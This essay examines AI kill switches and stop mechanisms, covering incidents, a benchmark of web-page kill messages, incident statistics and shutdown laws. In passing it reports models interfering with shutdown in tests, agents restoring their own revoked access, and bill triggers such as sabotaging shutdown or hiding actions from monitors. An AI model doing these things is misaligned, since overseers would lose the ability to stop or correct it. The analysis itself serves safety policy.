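A car parked at the kerb is much safer than one stopped in a junction, but to reach the kerb it has to keep driving with the same software that may have caused the problem. Cutting the power avoids relying on that software but may leave the car somewhere dangerous. The compromise used for category 1 stops on machines could also work here. The car would have a limited time to pull over, after which an independent circuit would stop it wherever it was.

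A self-driving car still needs attention after it stops. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reported that idling cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* (The Machine Record) reported that some needed towing, though nobody reported injuries. Remote staff can't drive a car with a flat battery to the kerb, so a long halt leaves fewer ways to end it. In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

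Opinions differ somewhat on the remedy. After the power cut, Waymo began giving its cars more information about outages so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it removes some of the human checks the company had introduced as a precaution. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophe, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. His demand seems more important, because an earthquake could cut off the remote staff as well as the traffic lights.

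### An agent halted halfway through a purchase

Suppose the purchasing agent buys a pallet of batteries in four steps. It reserves the goods, pays for them, books a lorry and updates the stock records. An operator halts it just after it pays. The warehouse has paid for batteries that no lorry will collect, and its records still show an empty shelf. The next morning an employee sees the empty shelf and orders the batteries again.

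Within a single database, programmers solve this problem by grouping several changes into one transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none does. This is rarely possible when the steps involve a supplier, a bank and a haulage company with separate systems. The designer then has to prepare an action that reverses each step, such as cancelling the reservation or requesting a refund. Each step also has to be recorded before the agent takes it, so that someone can see how far the agent got. Giving each purchase a unique number also helps, because the supplier can then recognise and reject a repeated order.

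Something other than the halted agent has to carry out the reversals. A short conventional program or an employee with a checklist could do this. Perez notes that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and that a clean stop has to deal with each of them. He also cites a survey that found many agents in use have no way to undo their actions.

Stopping the agent partway through a purchase can be better than letting it finish, because the purchase may itself be the problem, for example if the supplier is a fraud. Suppose clearing up a half-finished purchase costs €200 and completing a fraudulent one costs €10,000. Halting at once is then cheaper whenever the chance of fraud exceeds 2%. When someone has pressed an emergency stop, the chance that something is wrong with the current step is probably much higher than that.

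Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger. Stopping the agent afterwards is too late to make these actions safe, so it should need a person's approval before taking them.

### Cancelled orders and open positions

Stopping a trading program does not remove the risk from trades it has already made. An order is an offer to buy or sell. Once someone accepts it, the trader has a position, which gains or loses value as prices move, whether or not the program is still running.

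In the days before 1 August 2012, technicians at the American broker Knight Capital installed new trading software on only seven of its eight servers. When the market opened that day, incoming orders triggered obsolete code on the eighth server, which kept sending orders to the market without recording that the incoming orders had already been filled. The software had no learned components. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, Knight traded more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes. By the end, it had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in 74 others.

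Stopping the program would not have removed these positions. If prices moved 1% against Knight across all of them, it would lose about $66 million. Closing them quickly would also push prices against Knight. The company eventually lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff made things worse when they tried to stop the program. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and incoming orders then triggered the obsolete code on those servers too. Going back to an earlier version is a common way to deal with faulty software, but it is safe only if the earlier version is safe to run.

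Article 12 of the European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 now requires trading firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues they use. A firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. This is an unusually precise legal definition of a stop, but it doesn't cover positions the firm already holds. A firm in Knight's situation could cancel every outstanding order and still be exposed to price movements on billions of dollars of positions.

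Cancelling orders still helps, because it limits how large the positions become. If Knight's positions grew evenly over the 45 minutes, halting all trading after five minutes would have left them at about a ninth of their final size. The firm would then need a second procedure to reach a safe state, in which people decide what to sell, what to keep and how to offset the remaining risk. If a trading agent normally makes those decisions, the firm needs someone else who can make them.

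### What takes over from the AI

Power grids and water treatment plants often can't stop without causing harm, so something else has to take over when their AI is stopped. On 3 December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies from seven countries, including the United States, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers the use of AI in computer systems that control physical processes. The guidance asks operators to ensure that any process involving AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. It also says the AI should "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations" and that safety procedures should explain how to bypass or replace it.

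The agencies also ask operators to set thresholds for switching back to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's output falls below a required level of performance or safety, but they don't suggest any values. They say that contracts with suppliers should specify when AI features can be switched off, and that the operator should control this. They advise against letting AI actively control equipment without human involvement, and conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

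In the warehouse, a fallback could be a simple program that sends the robots along fixed routes at walking pace. Deliveries would slow down, but the decision to stop would be much easier because the owner could switch off the learned planner without leaving 20 robots stopped in the aisles. The fallback should run on separate hardware, or a fault that disabled the planner could disable the fallback too.

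Manual control is a less dependable fallback than it sounds. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. A plant could formally satisfy the guidance even if nobody on the night shift had run the process by hand for two years. Regular practice would help, but it costs money and the guidance is voluntary.

### Keeping the stop independent of the model

A machine's emergency stop is independent if it works even when the computer driving the machine has failed. For an AI system, the stop must also work without the model's cooperation. In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Independence would still be needed if none had, because a model may also fail to act on a stop command when it has misunderstood its instructions or its server has hung.

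The stop should act on the program, the credentials or the equipment, and the agent should have no permission to change the stop. If the purchasing agent can manage user accounts, for example, it might restore its own access after someone revokes it. Ansari's findings also support putting controls outside the model. Fine-tuning, or further training, can remove restrictions built into a model, while controls on the surrounding platform can remain in place.

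A stop that runs on software needs protection from attackers as well as from the agent, even if it is separate from the model. Perez describes malicious software, later named Triton, that was designed to reprogram the controllers that bring a Saudi petrochemical plant to a safe state. Investigators found it in 2017 only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

Sometimes the person who wants to stop an agent has none of the controls its operator could use, such as a website owner dealing with a stranger's agent. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tests whether text on a web page can halt such an agent, an approach the paper calls an external kill switch. Its benchmark, KILLBENCH, contains 550 harmful requests, such as collecting people's personal details, and tests agents built on several models. The researchers placed a message on the second page each agent visited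 and recorded whether the agent stopped there before doing anything harmful.

Of the four kinds of message tested, the most effective immediately stopped the agent in an average of 47% of the runs in which it reached the message, and the least effective in 4%. Results varied widely between models. Averaged over all four kinds of message, the rate was 46% for GPT-5.2 and 9% for Gemma 4. The best combination of model, agent design and message reached 98%. Rates fell sharply when the agents had instructions to ignore such messages, and a malicious operator could easily add those instructions.

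This is very unreliable as an emergency stop. It failed on 53% of demands, compared with the 1% assumed for the warehouse's button. In some of those failures, the agent stopped later, after doing part of the harmful task. Real success rates would probably be lower than 47%, because Lee and colleagues made sure that every agent that got that far saw the message. If only half of agents saw it, the overall success rate would be about 0.5 × 0.47, or 24%.

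The messages also stopped agents that were doing legitimate work. Without a message, an agent built on GPT-5.2 completed 79% of 250 harmless tasks. It completed 22% with the message that was most effective on average, and less than 2% with two of the others. Suppose 10,000 agents visit a website and 100 of them are malicious. Based on the GPT-5.2 figures, the most effective message would immediately stop about 50 of the malicious agents, but it would also prevent the other 9,900 agents from completing about 5,600 legitimate tasks.

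The researchers ran each test only once and tested harmless tasks on a single model, so small differences in the results mean little. They measured whether agents stopped, but not whether this prevented real harm. But the main result, that such messages work unreliably and disrupt legitimate agents, is too large to be due to chance in a single run.

Lee and colleagues did not test methods that leave the agent no choice, such as shutting down the model at its provider or blocking its access to tools. A website owner can't do either to someone else's agent, but can close its account or refuse its connections. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by OpenAI's agents with its own defences, before it knew whose agents they were.

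## Who may stop a system, and on what evidence

Hugging Face didn't need permission to stop the agents that had broken into its systems, because the systems were its own. Other people who see an AI system going wrong may have no way to stop it, or no authority to use the controls they have. Some have the means and the authority but can't tell whether what they have seen is serious enough to justify a stop.

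Authority is the right to stop a system, and a trigger is the evidence that justifies stopping it. Anyone present may stop an escalator when they see a person in danger. In a chemical plant, trained operators may stop the process when, for example, the pressure or temperature reaches a limit that engineers set before the plant opened. For an AI agent that runs on one company's servers and acts through accounts at several others, it is often unsettled who may stop it and on what evidence.

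### Missed stops and spurious stops

A person with authority to stop a system can fail to stop it when a dangerous condition requires it (a missed stop) or stop it when there is no danger (a spurious stop).

How much evidence a stop needs depends on what each error costs. If a stop costs the same whether or not the danger is real, stopping is worthwhile when:

chance that the danger is real > cost of the stop ÷ harm the stop would prevent

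Suppose halting one warehouse robot costs €50 in lost work and might prevent an injury that costs €100,000. Stopping it is worthwhile if the chance of injury is above 0.05%, so a worker should press the button even if they are 99.9% sure that the robot will miss their colleague. Halting all 20 robots might cost €5,000, which raises the threshold to 5%. Workers can't do this calculation while a robot is heading towards someone, which is a good reason for ISO's rule that people should be able to press the button without considering the effects. The designer does it for them, and keeps the cost of a stop low enough that almost any suspicion justifies one.

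Giving more people the authority to stop a system reduces missed stops but increases spurious ones. Suppose a warehouse has two dangerous situations a year. If only the shift supervisor may stop the whole fleet, the supervisor does so in time in 10% of them and makes one spurious stop every five years. If all 30 staff may stop it, someone does so in time in half of them, but if each person makes spurious stops at the supervisor's rate, there are six a year. Letting everyone stop the fleet therefore prevents 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8 injuries a year, worth €80,000, and adds 5.8 spurious stops, which cost €29,000. The warehouse should let everyone stop the fleet unless a spurious stop costs more than about €13,800.

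### The unused button at Davis station

The escalator death described in the first section shows that people with the authority to stop a machine might not do so, even when the danger is visible. Steven McCluskey fell at Davis station, near Boston, shortly before five in the morning on 27 February, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Hoodline (2026), relaying an investigation by the broadcaster NBC10 Boston, reported that more than a dozen people walked past him. It took about 18 minutes for anyone to call the emergency number, and more than 22 for a transit employee to press the stop button.

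All of those people were allowed to press it. The transit authority said afterwards that "anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency", according to The Nightly's *Escalator accident*. Perez notes that two riders pulled at McCluskey briefly before moving on, so at least some were willing to help. Perhaps they did not notice the button, or thought it was for staff.

A crowd offers less protection than it seems to. If each of the 12 passers-by had independently had a 20% chance of pressing the emergency stop, there was about a 7% chance that none of them would. If each had only a 5% chance, that figure rises to 54%. People also take cues from one another, so the real chance that nobody would press it may have been higher. But this is one case, and it became known because nobody acted, so it may not be typical. Perez cites a study of street-camera footage in which at least one bystander stepped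 in during nine out of ten public conflicts.

Telling riders about the stop button is a cheap remedy. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to look for the buttons as they approach an escalator. In the second accident on the Davis escalator, the person just ahead pressed the button and the rider who fell had only a hand injury, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). Elevator World (2026) reported that the transit authority praised whoever pressed it.

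Publicising an emergency stop can encourage misuse. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority once chose not to advertise its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider. Washington's escalators also had a "glide stop" for non-emergencies, which brought the steps to a halt within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres). A gentler emergency stop would make needless presses less harmful, but it would also take longer to free someone.

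Trained people also fail to stop when they should. Airline pilots must abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but according to an industry study that Perez cites, they do so only about 3% of the time. When alarms sounded at a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, the operators had the authority to stop the process, but they attributed the alarms to a familiar problem with condensate. The actual cause was a toxic chemical, which escaped and killed four workers.

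### Anyone present, or only some people

The case for letting anyone stop a system is that the first person to see the danger often has no formal role. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account on the system. The child couldn't use a stop control that requires a password, but could use a plain switch on the oven.

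This works well when a stop is safe and affects only what the person can see. But a train that halts in a tunnel can trap passengers with the smoke they wanted to escape, and it delays the trains behind it. On current British trains, the passenger alarm therefore applies the brakes only if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations it alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform. Some passengers also misuse the alarms. Greater Anglia, a British operator, counted 219 malicious uses in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

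When a stop becomes a request, the person making it also can't tell whether anyone received it. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track. Investigators found that the lack of a visible response had made the fear spread. In a similar incident at Clapham Common in 2023, about 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got themselves off a train. Telling passengers immediately that help was coming would have taken little effort.

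Oil refineries in California divide authority differently. After a fire at a Chevron refinery in 2012, the state required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. A worker who smells gas can recommend stopping, while someone who knows what an abrupt halt would do controls the shutdown sequence. This is slower than letting any employee press a stop button, and it depends on the operator taking the recommendation seriously.

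Letting any user stop an entire AI system is impractical because there are so many users. If 100 million people used a model and one in a million stopped it without cause on a given day, it would be shut down 100 times that day.

An impersonator can also send a stop command. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Someone has to stand beside an escalator to press its stop button, but a stop command to an agent can come from anywhere, so something other than the agent should verify who sent it.

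A sensible compromise is to let fewer people order larger stops. Any worker could stop a robot, and perhaps the fleet. Any user could halt an assistant's work on their own task, any employee of the warehouse could halt its purchasing agent, and only a few people at the developer could halt the model. The small stops could then serve as evidence for a large one. Suppose users of an assistant needlessly halt it five times an hour on average across the whole service. If they act independently, 15 or more halts in the same hour would occur by chance only about twice a year, so the developer could pause the service whenever that happened while staff looked for a common cause. This threshold would be useless if a rumour or an organised group made many people halt the assistant at once, but a needless pause twice a year is acceptable. Counting halts would also catch an assistant that drifts from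 its task in small steps, none of which looks serious to the person who sees it.

### What stopped AI systems in recorded incidents

Perez's finding that nothing stopped the system in roughly 80% of incidents comes from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. He took 1,480 incidents from the May 2026 edition and used 80 of them to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified the other 1,400. They first labelled whether AI was central or incidental to the harm. He excluded the 187 incidents in which it was incidental, leaving 1,213. For each of these, the models labelled what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been possible.

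The system was not stopped in 972 of the incidents. In the other 241, people in institutions decided on most of the stops: companies withdrew the system 76 times, government bodies ordered it to stop 58 times, courts did so 41 times, and platforms or cloud providers cut it off 34 times. A technical cutoff built into the system accounted for the remaining 32 stops, about 13%.

A stop can be hard to distinguish from a later reaction. In 2016 a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of use within days, but Perez did not count this as a stop because the harm was already complete. He did count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. The two cases look much alike, and a different rule for them could raise or lower the 80%.

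In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system and didn't, as at Davis station. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either nobody had the legal authority to require it or nobody had built the technology for it. Which of the two was missing depended heavily on the kind of harm and on how autonomously the system acted. The table breaks down the 632 incidents by each factor.

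| Incidents | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System not agentic | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic system | 5 | 30 | 14% |

One of Perez's examples of missing authority is COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Its operators could have switched it off, but the courts that heard challenges to it let it continue, and no other body intervened. The mall robot case lacked technology instead, since a new law would not have made the robot detect the child. Of the 51 cases of physical harm where technology was missing, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems rather than machinery, mostly through self-harm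 or bad medical advice.

The models' classifications are unreliable in places. In 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system. But most incidents had no stop, so two coders guessing in the same proportions would have agreed in about 63%. The models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in 60% of incidents, compared with about 41% by guessing. Perez resolved the disagreements using a procedure he settled on after seeing how the models differed on 200 incidents. He also rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, and changed five. This shows that both models can make the same mistake, but not how often, because he had picked hard cases.

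The finding about missing authority depends even more on Perez's own decision to count deepfakes and other harmful content spread through platforms as cases of missing authority, although reliable screening of such content is not technically feasible either. Moving all 236 informational cases to the other column would reduce the share missing authority from 80% to 43%. The contrast with robots and vehicles would be weaker but would remain, because the economic and societal figures are so high. However, some of the economic and societal cases also involve such content.

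The 80% does not measure how often attempts to stop AI systems fail, because the database collects incidents, and a stop that quietly prevented harm would seldom appear in it. More autonomous systems were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for systems that were not agentic. Perez can't tell whether this is because people watch them more warily or because they are more dangerous. The models' answers also differed more on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it.

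### The law in force

In Perez's survey of 40 AI governance instruments, seven had binding stopping requirements. That count slightly understates how common such requirements are in law. Twelve of the 40 are international texts, standards or corporate frameworks, most of which are not binding, and another 13 are American state laws on companion chatbots. Excluding the 12 and counting the 13 state laws as one leaves 16 national and regional instruments, seven of which have binding stopping requirements.

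Most of the seven, however, deal with services. One Californian law, for example, requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content. Two Chinese measures let regulators order a provider to suspend its service, usually after the provider has refused to correct a violation. Only the laws of the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam provide for stopping an AI system in operation.

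The EU's AI Act sets out who can stop a system mainly in two articles. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider of a high-risk system to build in a "stop" button. Under Article 26(5), the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. If a bank notices that its credit-scoring system has begun rejecting applicants for no good reason, it must stop using the system, but it cannot decide whether other banks stop too.

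The bank may struggle to recognise the trigger because it sees only its own results, while the provider knows the model and writes the instructions. Public authorities may not press the Article 14 button either, although they have separate powers to take a system off the market. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

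South Korea comes closer to a public emergency stop. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. That trigger is clear and does not depend on the company's assessment. But the minister responsible can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could make a valid request that nobody can carry out. Any agency may act but none is required to, which Perez considers a poor arrangement for an emergency. South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, adds a power to order companies to end violations of their safety duties, but only after an investigation.

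Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, divides the responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the competent authority may also require a suspension when necessary. For systems that were running before the law took effect, the authority may act before an incident, once it determines that they pose a risk of serious harm. This difference seems backwards, since waiting for an incident makes no more sense for a new system.

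### Proposed shutdown powers in the United States

No American law written for AI lets the government stop a running system. When the US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, it used export controls. The following month, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Its main provision would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). When Perez wrote in October, the bill had gone to a House subcommittee and Moran was its only cosponsor.

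The bill would cover few companies. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, it would apply to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop and that earn their operators at least $500 million a year. The warehouse's planner would fall far outside these limits. If the purchasing agent depends on a covered model, an order against that model could stop the agent and those of every other customer.

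The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order through the cybersecurity agency CISA after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to carry out the order, keep its records and the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and confirm that it had complied. Officials could then check compliance through audits and inspections. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

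The triggers include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors, gaining unauthorised access to its own weights or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. Unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage would also count. The damage triggers are fairly easy to verify, but they come too late for the first victims. Stopping a system because of its behaviour could prevent that harm, but someone has to interpret what the model is doing, often from records that only its developer holds.

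The bill partly makes up for this by requiring orders to be proportionate, so a company might first have to restrict access or disable one capability. If shutting down a model for a day would cost its users $50 million, and officials fear $100 million of damage, the threshold formula would justify a shutdown only if they thought the danger more likely than not. If disabling one capability would cost $1 million and prevent the same damage, a chance of just over 1% would be enough. Weak evidence can therefore justify a narrow measure, provided that officials know which capability is causing the danger.

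California may go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, presents recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would need verified protocols for shutting down their models, and independent testers would examine the models during training, development and deployment. Verification matters because a company may believe it can shut down a model but never have tested this. Lawmakers would still have to turn these recommendations into law.

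In September 2024, California's governor vetoed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a model completely and to consider whether doing so would disrupt critical infrastructure. The PAUSE Act, another California bill, also did not pass. If a user made a second credible statement of suicidal crisis within 72 hours, it would have required a companion chatbot to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange. This trigger could be unusually precise because it dealt with one kind of danger and one conversation at a time.

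### Objections to shutdown powers

Critics of the proposals think the triggers are too vague. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that it remains unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would switch off and when it would be justified. The criticism is fair for a trigger such as a goal the developer never intended, which could describe a chatbot that has learned to flatter its users. Listing every dangerous behaviour in advance would not solve the problem, because a new kind of model would soon do something that wasn't on the list. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules offer a partial answer to this uncertainty. If a train set off a warning charge on the rails and no further signal followed, the driver had to treat the lack of a signal as a danger signal. Regulators could similarly treat a developer's failure to provide records as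 grounds for a temporary restriction.

A government could also use the power to stop AI systems for other purposes, such as punishing a company that has displeased it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the bill was more likely to be misused or create new problems than to stop an emergency. The Fable 5 episode supports his concern. The government cited a way around the model's safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities.

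But the government did this without a shutdown law. A statute could make such orders harder to abuse by allowing them only under stated conditions. Anthropic itself accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, under a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Perez proposes that every order give reasons and expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary. Companies would also get a prompt review.

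Court review would give AI companies only limited protection from a stop order, because a company could win its case and still be kept offline by a second order. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court ruled that this was not contempt, because the injunction covered only the first order.

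Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and no longer compete to be safer. That can happen, but there is little sign that competition alone has produced good arrangements for stopping systems. Perez examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft and found that none requires the company to build the ability to halt a running model. Companies may do more than their frameworks require, as OpenAI's rule about pausing activity after an alarm suggests, but a legal minimum would matter most for companies that don't.

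The hardest objection to answer is that stopping a model disrupts the people who depend on it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, developers might have to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version, and they would have to warn users where possible. A hospital that had built its scheduling around the model would still need to have a fallback ready. The earlier version might also share the fault, as Knight Capital's old code did. Poor fallbacks also make missed stops more likely, because officials will hesitate to order a shutdown that they know would close hospitals.

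## What a count of stops measures

At the end of a year, the warehouse can count the emergency stops in its log. The argument for doing so has three premises. The first is that each stop shows the earlier safeguards failed, since nobody has a reason to press the button if the robot keeps clear of people. The second is that each stop relies on one of the last safeguards, which will sometimes fail. The third is that stopping has its own costs and risks. If all three are true, a rising count is bad news even when nobody has been hurt, and the owner can act on it long before there are enough injuries to count.

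### Whether the argument holds

The claim about earlier safeguards fits automatic trips in process plants well. *Key Performance Indicators (KPI) for installed SIS* (Goteti, 2017), a presentation by a consultant at the engineering company Honeywell, gives the example of a pressure vessel. An ordinary controller holds the pressure at 3 bar. At 3.75 bar a trip shuts off the flow into the vessel, and at 4 bar a relief valve opens. If the trip acts because the pressure really has reached 3.75 bar, the controller has failed to hold the pressure where it should be.

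Safety devices sometimes trip when the process is fine. Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, that designers make these devices go to their safe state when they lose power or a sensor signal, which can cause more spurious trips. Such a trip is evidence of a fault in the safety equipment or its power supply, while the controller may be working perfectly. A worker may also press the emergency stop to sweep an aisle, which is not evidence of a fault in the planner or the scanner.

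The claim about demands fails for the same stops. Lundteigen does not count spurious activations or tests as demands. If the button had failed when the worker wanted to sweep the aisle, nobody would have been in danger. Demands can also occur without stops. *Process Safety Metrics*, a guide to safety statistics from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), counts each valid signal to a mechanical shutdown system as a demand "whether or not the device actually responds".

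The claim about costs and risks is true of almost every stop, including needless ones. Lundteigen gives the example of an airbag that inflates during normal driving and makes the driver lose control. Such risks are a good reason to count stops, but they don't show that fewer stops would be better. At the €50 per stop assumed earlier, 16 single-robot stops cost €800, and preventing one €100,000 injury would save 125 times that amount.

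### How process safety uses demands

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, classifies safety functions by how often a demand occurs. According to Lundteigen, a function is in low-demand mode if demands occur once a year or less on average, and in high-demand mode if they occur more often. Car airbags operate in low-demand mode, and machine emergency stops in high-demand mode. A third mode, continuous, covers functions that keep a system safe as part of its normal operation, such as train signalling.

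Engineers measure reliability in low-demand mode by the probability of failure on demand, and in the other two modes by the rate of dangerous failures per hour. Suppose a robot's stop circuit has 0.000002 dangerous failures per hour, or 0.008 in a year of 4,000 hours, and staff test it once a year. The average chance that the circuit is broken when needed is about half that, or 0.004. With one demand every two years, the circuit would fail to stop the robot about 0.5 × 0.004 = 0.002 times a year.

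When demands are frequent, the failure rate itself is the better measure, because the same multiplication can give too high a figure. With 50 demands a year, it gives 0.2 unprotected demands a year, 25 times the rate at which the circuit breaks. If staff repair the circuit the first time it fails to respond, each breakdown causes at most one unprotected demand, so the true figure is at most 0.008 a year.

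The warehouse's demand mode depends on which device is being rated. If the fleet meets 10 dangerous conditions a year, the button on each of the 20 robots faces an average of one demand every two years. A single wall button that stops the whole fleet could face all 10 each year. Lundteigen says that people sometimes debate the standard's boundary of one demand a year and that it may have been chosen for convenience.

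Oil and chemical companies also count demands to find out whether a plant is getting more dangerous, much as nuclear plants count unplanned reactor shutdowns. Many use the American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice RP 754, *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (current edition 2021), which sorts indicators into four tiers. Tier 1 covers the more serious releases of hazardous material, and Tier 2 covers the less serious ones. Tier 3 covers near misses, including demands on safety systems, and Tier 4 covers how well staff carry out safety routines. In Goteti's example, gas escaping through the relief valve belongs in Tier 1 or 2, depending on the amount. An activation of the trip belongs in Tier 3, and an overdue test of the trip belongs in Tier 4.

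The Tier 3 count can show that a plant's risk calculation was wrong. Goteti assumes that the controller fails once in ten years, that the trip fails on 4.4% of demands and that the relief valve fails on 1%. This gives 0.1 × 0.044 × 0.01 = 0.000044 serious injuries a year, or one in about 23,000 years, which is within the target of one in 10,000 years.

Suppose the trip acts twice in its first year, both times because the pressure was too high. If the controller failed only once in ten years on average, the chance of two or more failures in one year would be about 0.5%, so the assumed rate is probably too low. If the controller actually fails twice a year, the plant can expect a serious injury about every 1,100 years, roughly nine times as often as the target allows. The owner could learn this from the two trips, before anyone is hurt.

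CCPS advises against comparing Tier 3 counts between plants because they depend too much on the individual site. A plant whose trips are set close to its normal operating pressure will trip more often than a plant with wide margins, but may well be safer.

### Which stops to count, and how

Suppose a faulty update makes the planner send all 20 robots towards the same crowded aisle. The log records one stop if the supervisor presses the wall button, but 20 if workers press the button on each robot. With 16 other stops that year, the total is either 17 or 36, although the danger is the same.

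The right total depends on the purpose. The planner went wrong once, so the owner should count the update as one event when estimating how often that happens. But 20 robots braked and each could have dropped its load, so the risk from stopping was 20 times that of a single halt. The log should therefore record one event, its cause, the number of buttons pressed and the number of robots halted. Similarly, a report on San Francisco's 2025 power cut could count one stop, almost 1,600 stops, or about 60 if it included only the Waymo cars that people had to clear by hand.

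In process plants, too, one problem can trigger several actions or show up in several measurements. Lundteigen describes how one confirmed gas leak can close valves, cut the main power and start fire pumps across a site. Under CCPS's grouping rule for inspections, a vessel whose wall is too thin counts as one event, however many measurements show it.

Grouping stops by cause also avoids overstating how precisely the stop rate is known. Even 16 stops in a year, all with separate causes, would be compatible with a long-run average of anything from about 9 to 26 a year. If one update caused 20 stops, counting them separately would make the estimate look more precise, although the owner had learned about only one more failure. But if someone resets a robot and it heads for the same person ten minutes later, the second stop deserves its own entry, because the decision to restart was also a mistake.

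The number of stops then has to be divided by a measure of exposure. The warehouse's 16 stops in 80,000 robot-hours come to 0.2 per 1,000 robot-hours. CCPS divides the number of Tier 1 and 2 events by the hours people work and multiplies by 200,000, roughly the hours 100 full-time employees work in a year. This is convenient for comparing companies, but if a plant automates half its jobs and has as many releases as before, its rate doubles.

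Hours are also a poor unit for software agents, because agents can work at very different speeds. Suppose staff stop the purchasing agent three times in 1,000 hours while it takes 30 actions a minute. They then limit it to one action a minute, and the rate falls to 0.3 stops per 1,000 hours. Over the same change, the rate per million actions rises from about 1.7 to 5, so each action is three times as likely to lead to a stop. The owner needs the hourly rate to plan staffing and the rate per action to judge the agent.

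Finally, someone has to sort the stops. A stop is justified if there was a dangerous condition. It helps to divide the rest into spurious stops, in which a person or device mistook something for a danger, and misuse, in which the person knew there was no danger. Suppose 6 of the 16 stops were justified, 7 were spurious and 3 were misuse. Better training or a better sensor might reduce the spurious stops, while giving the robots a convenient normal stop might end the misuse.

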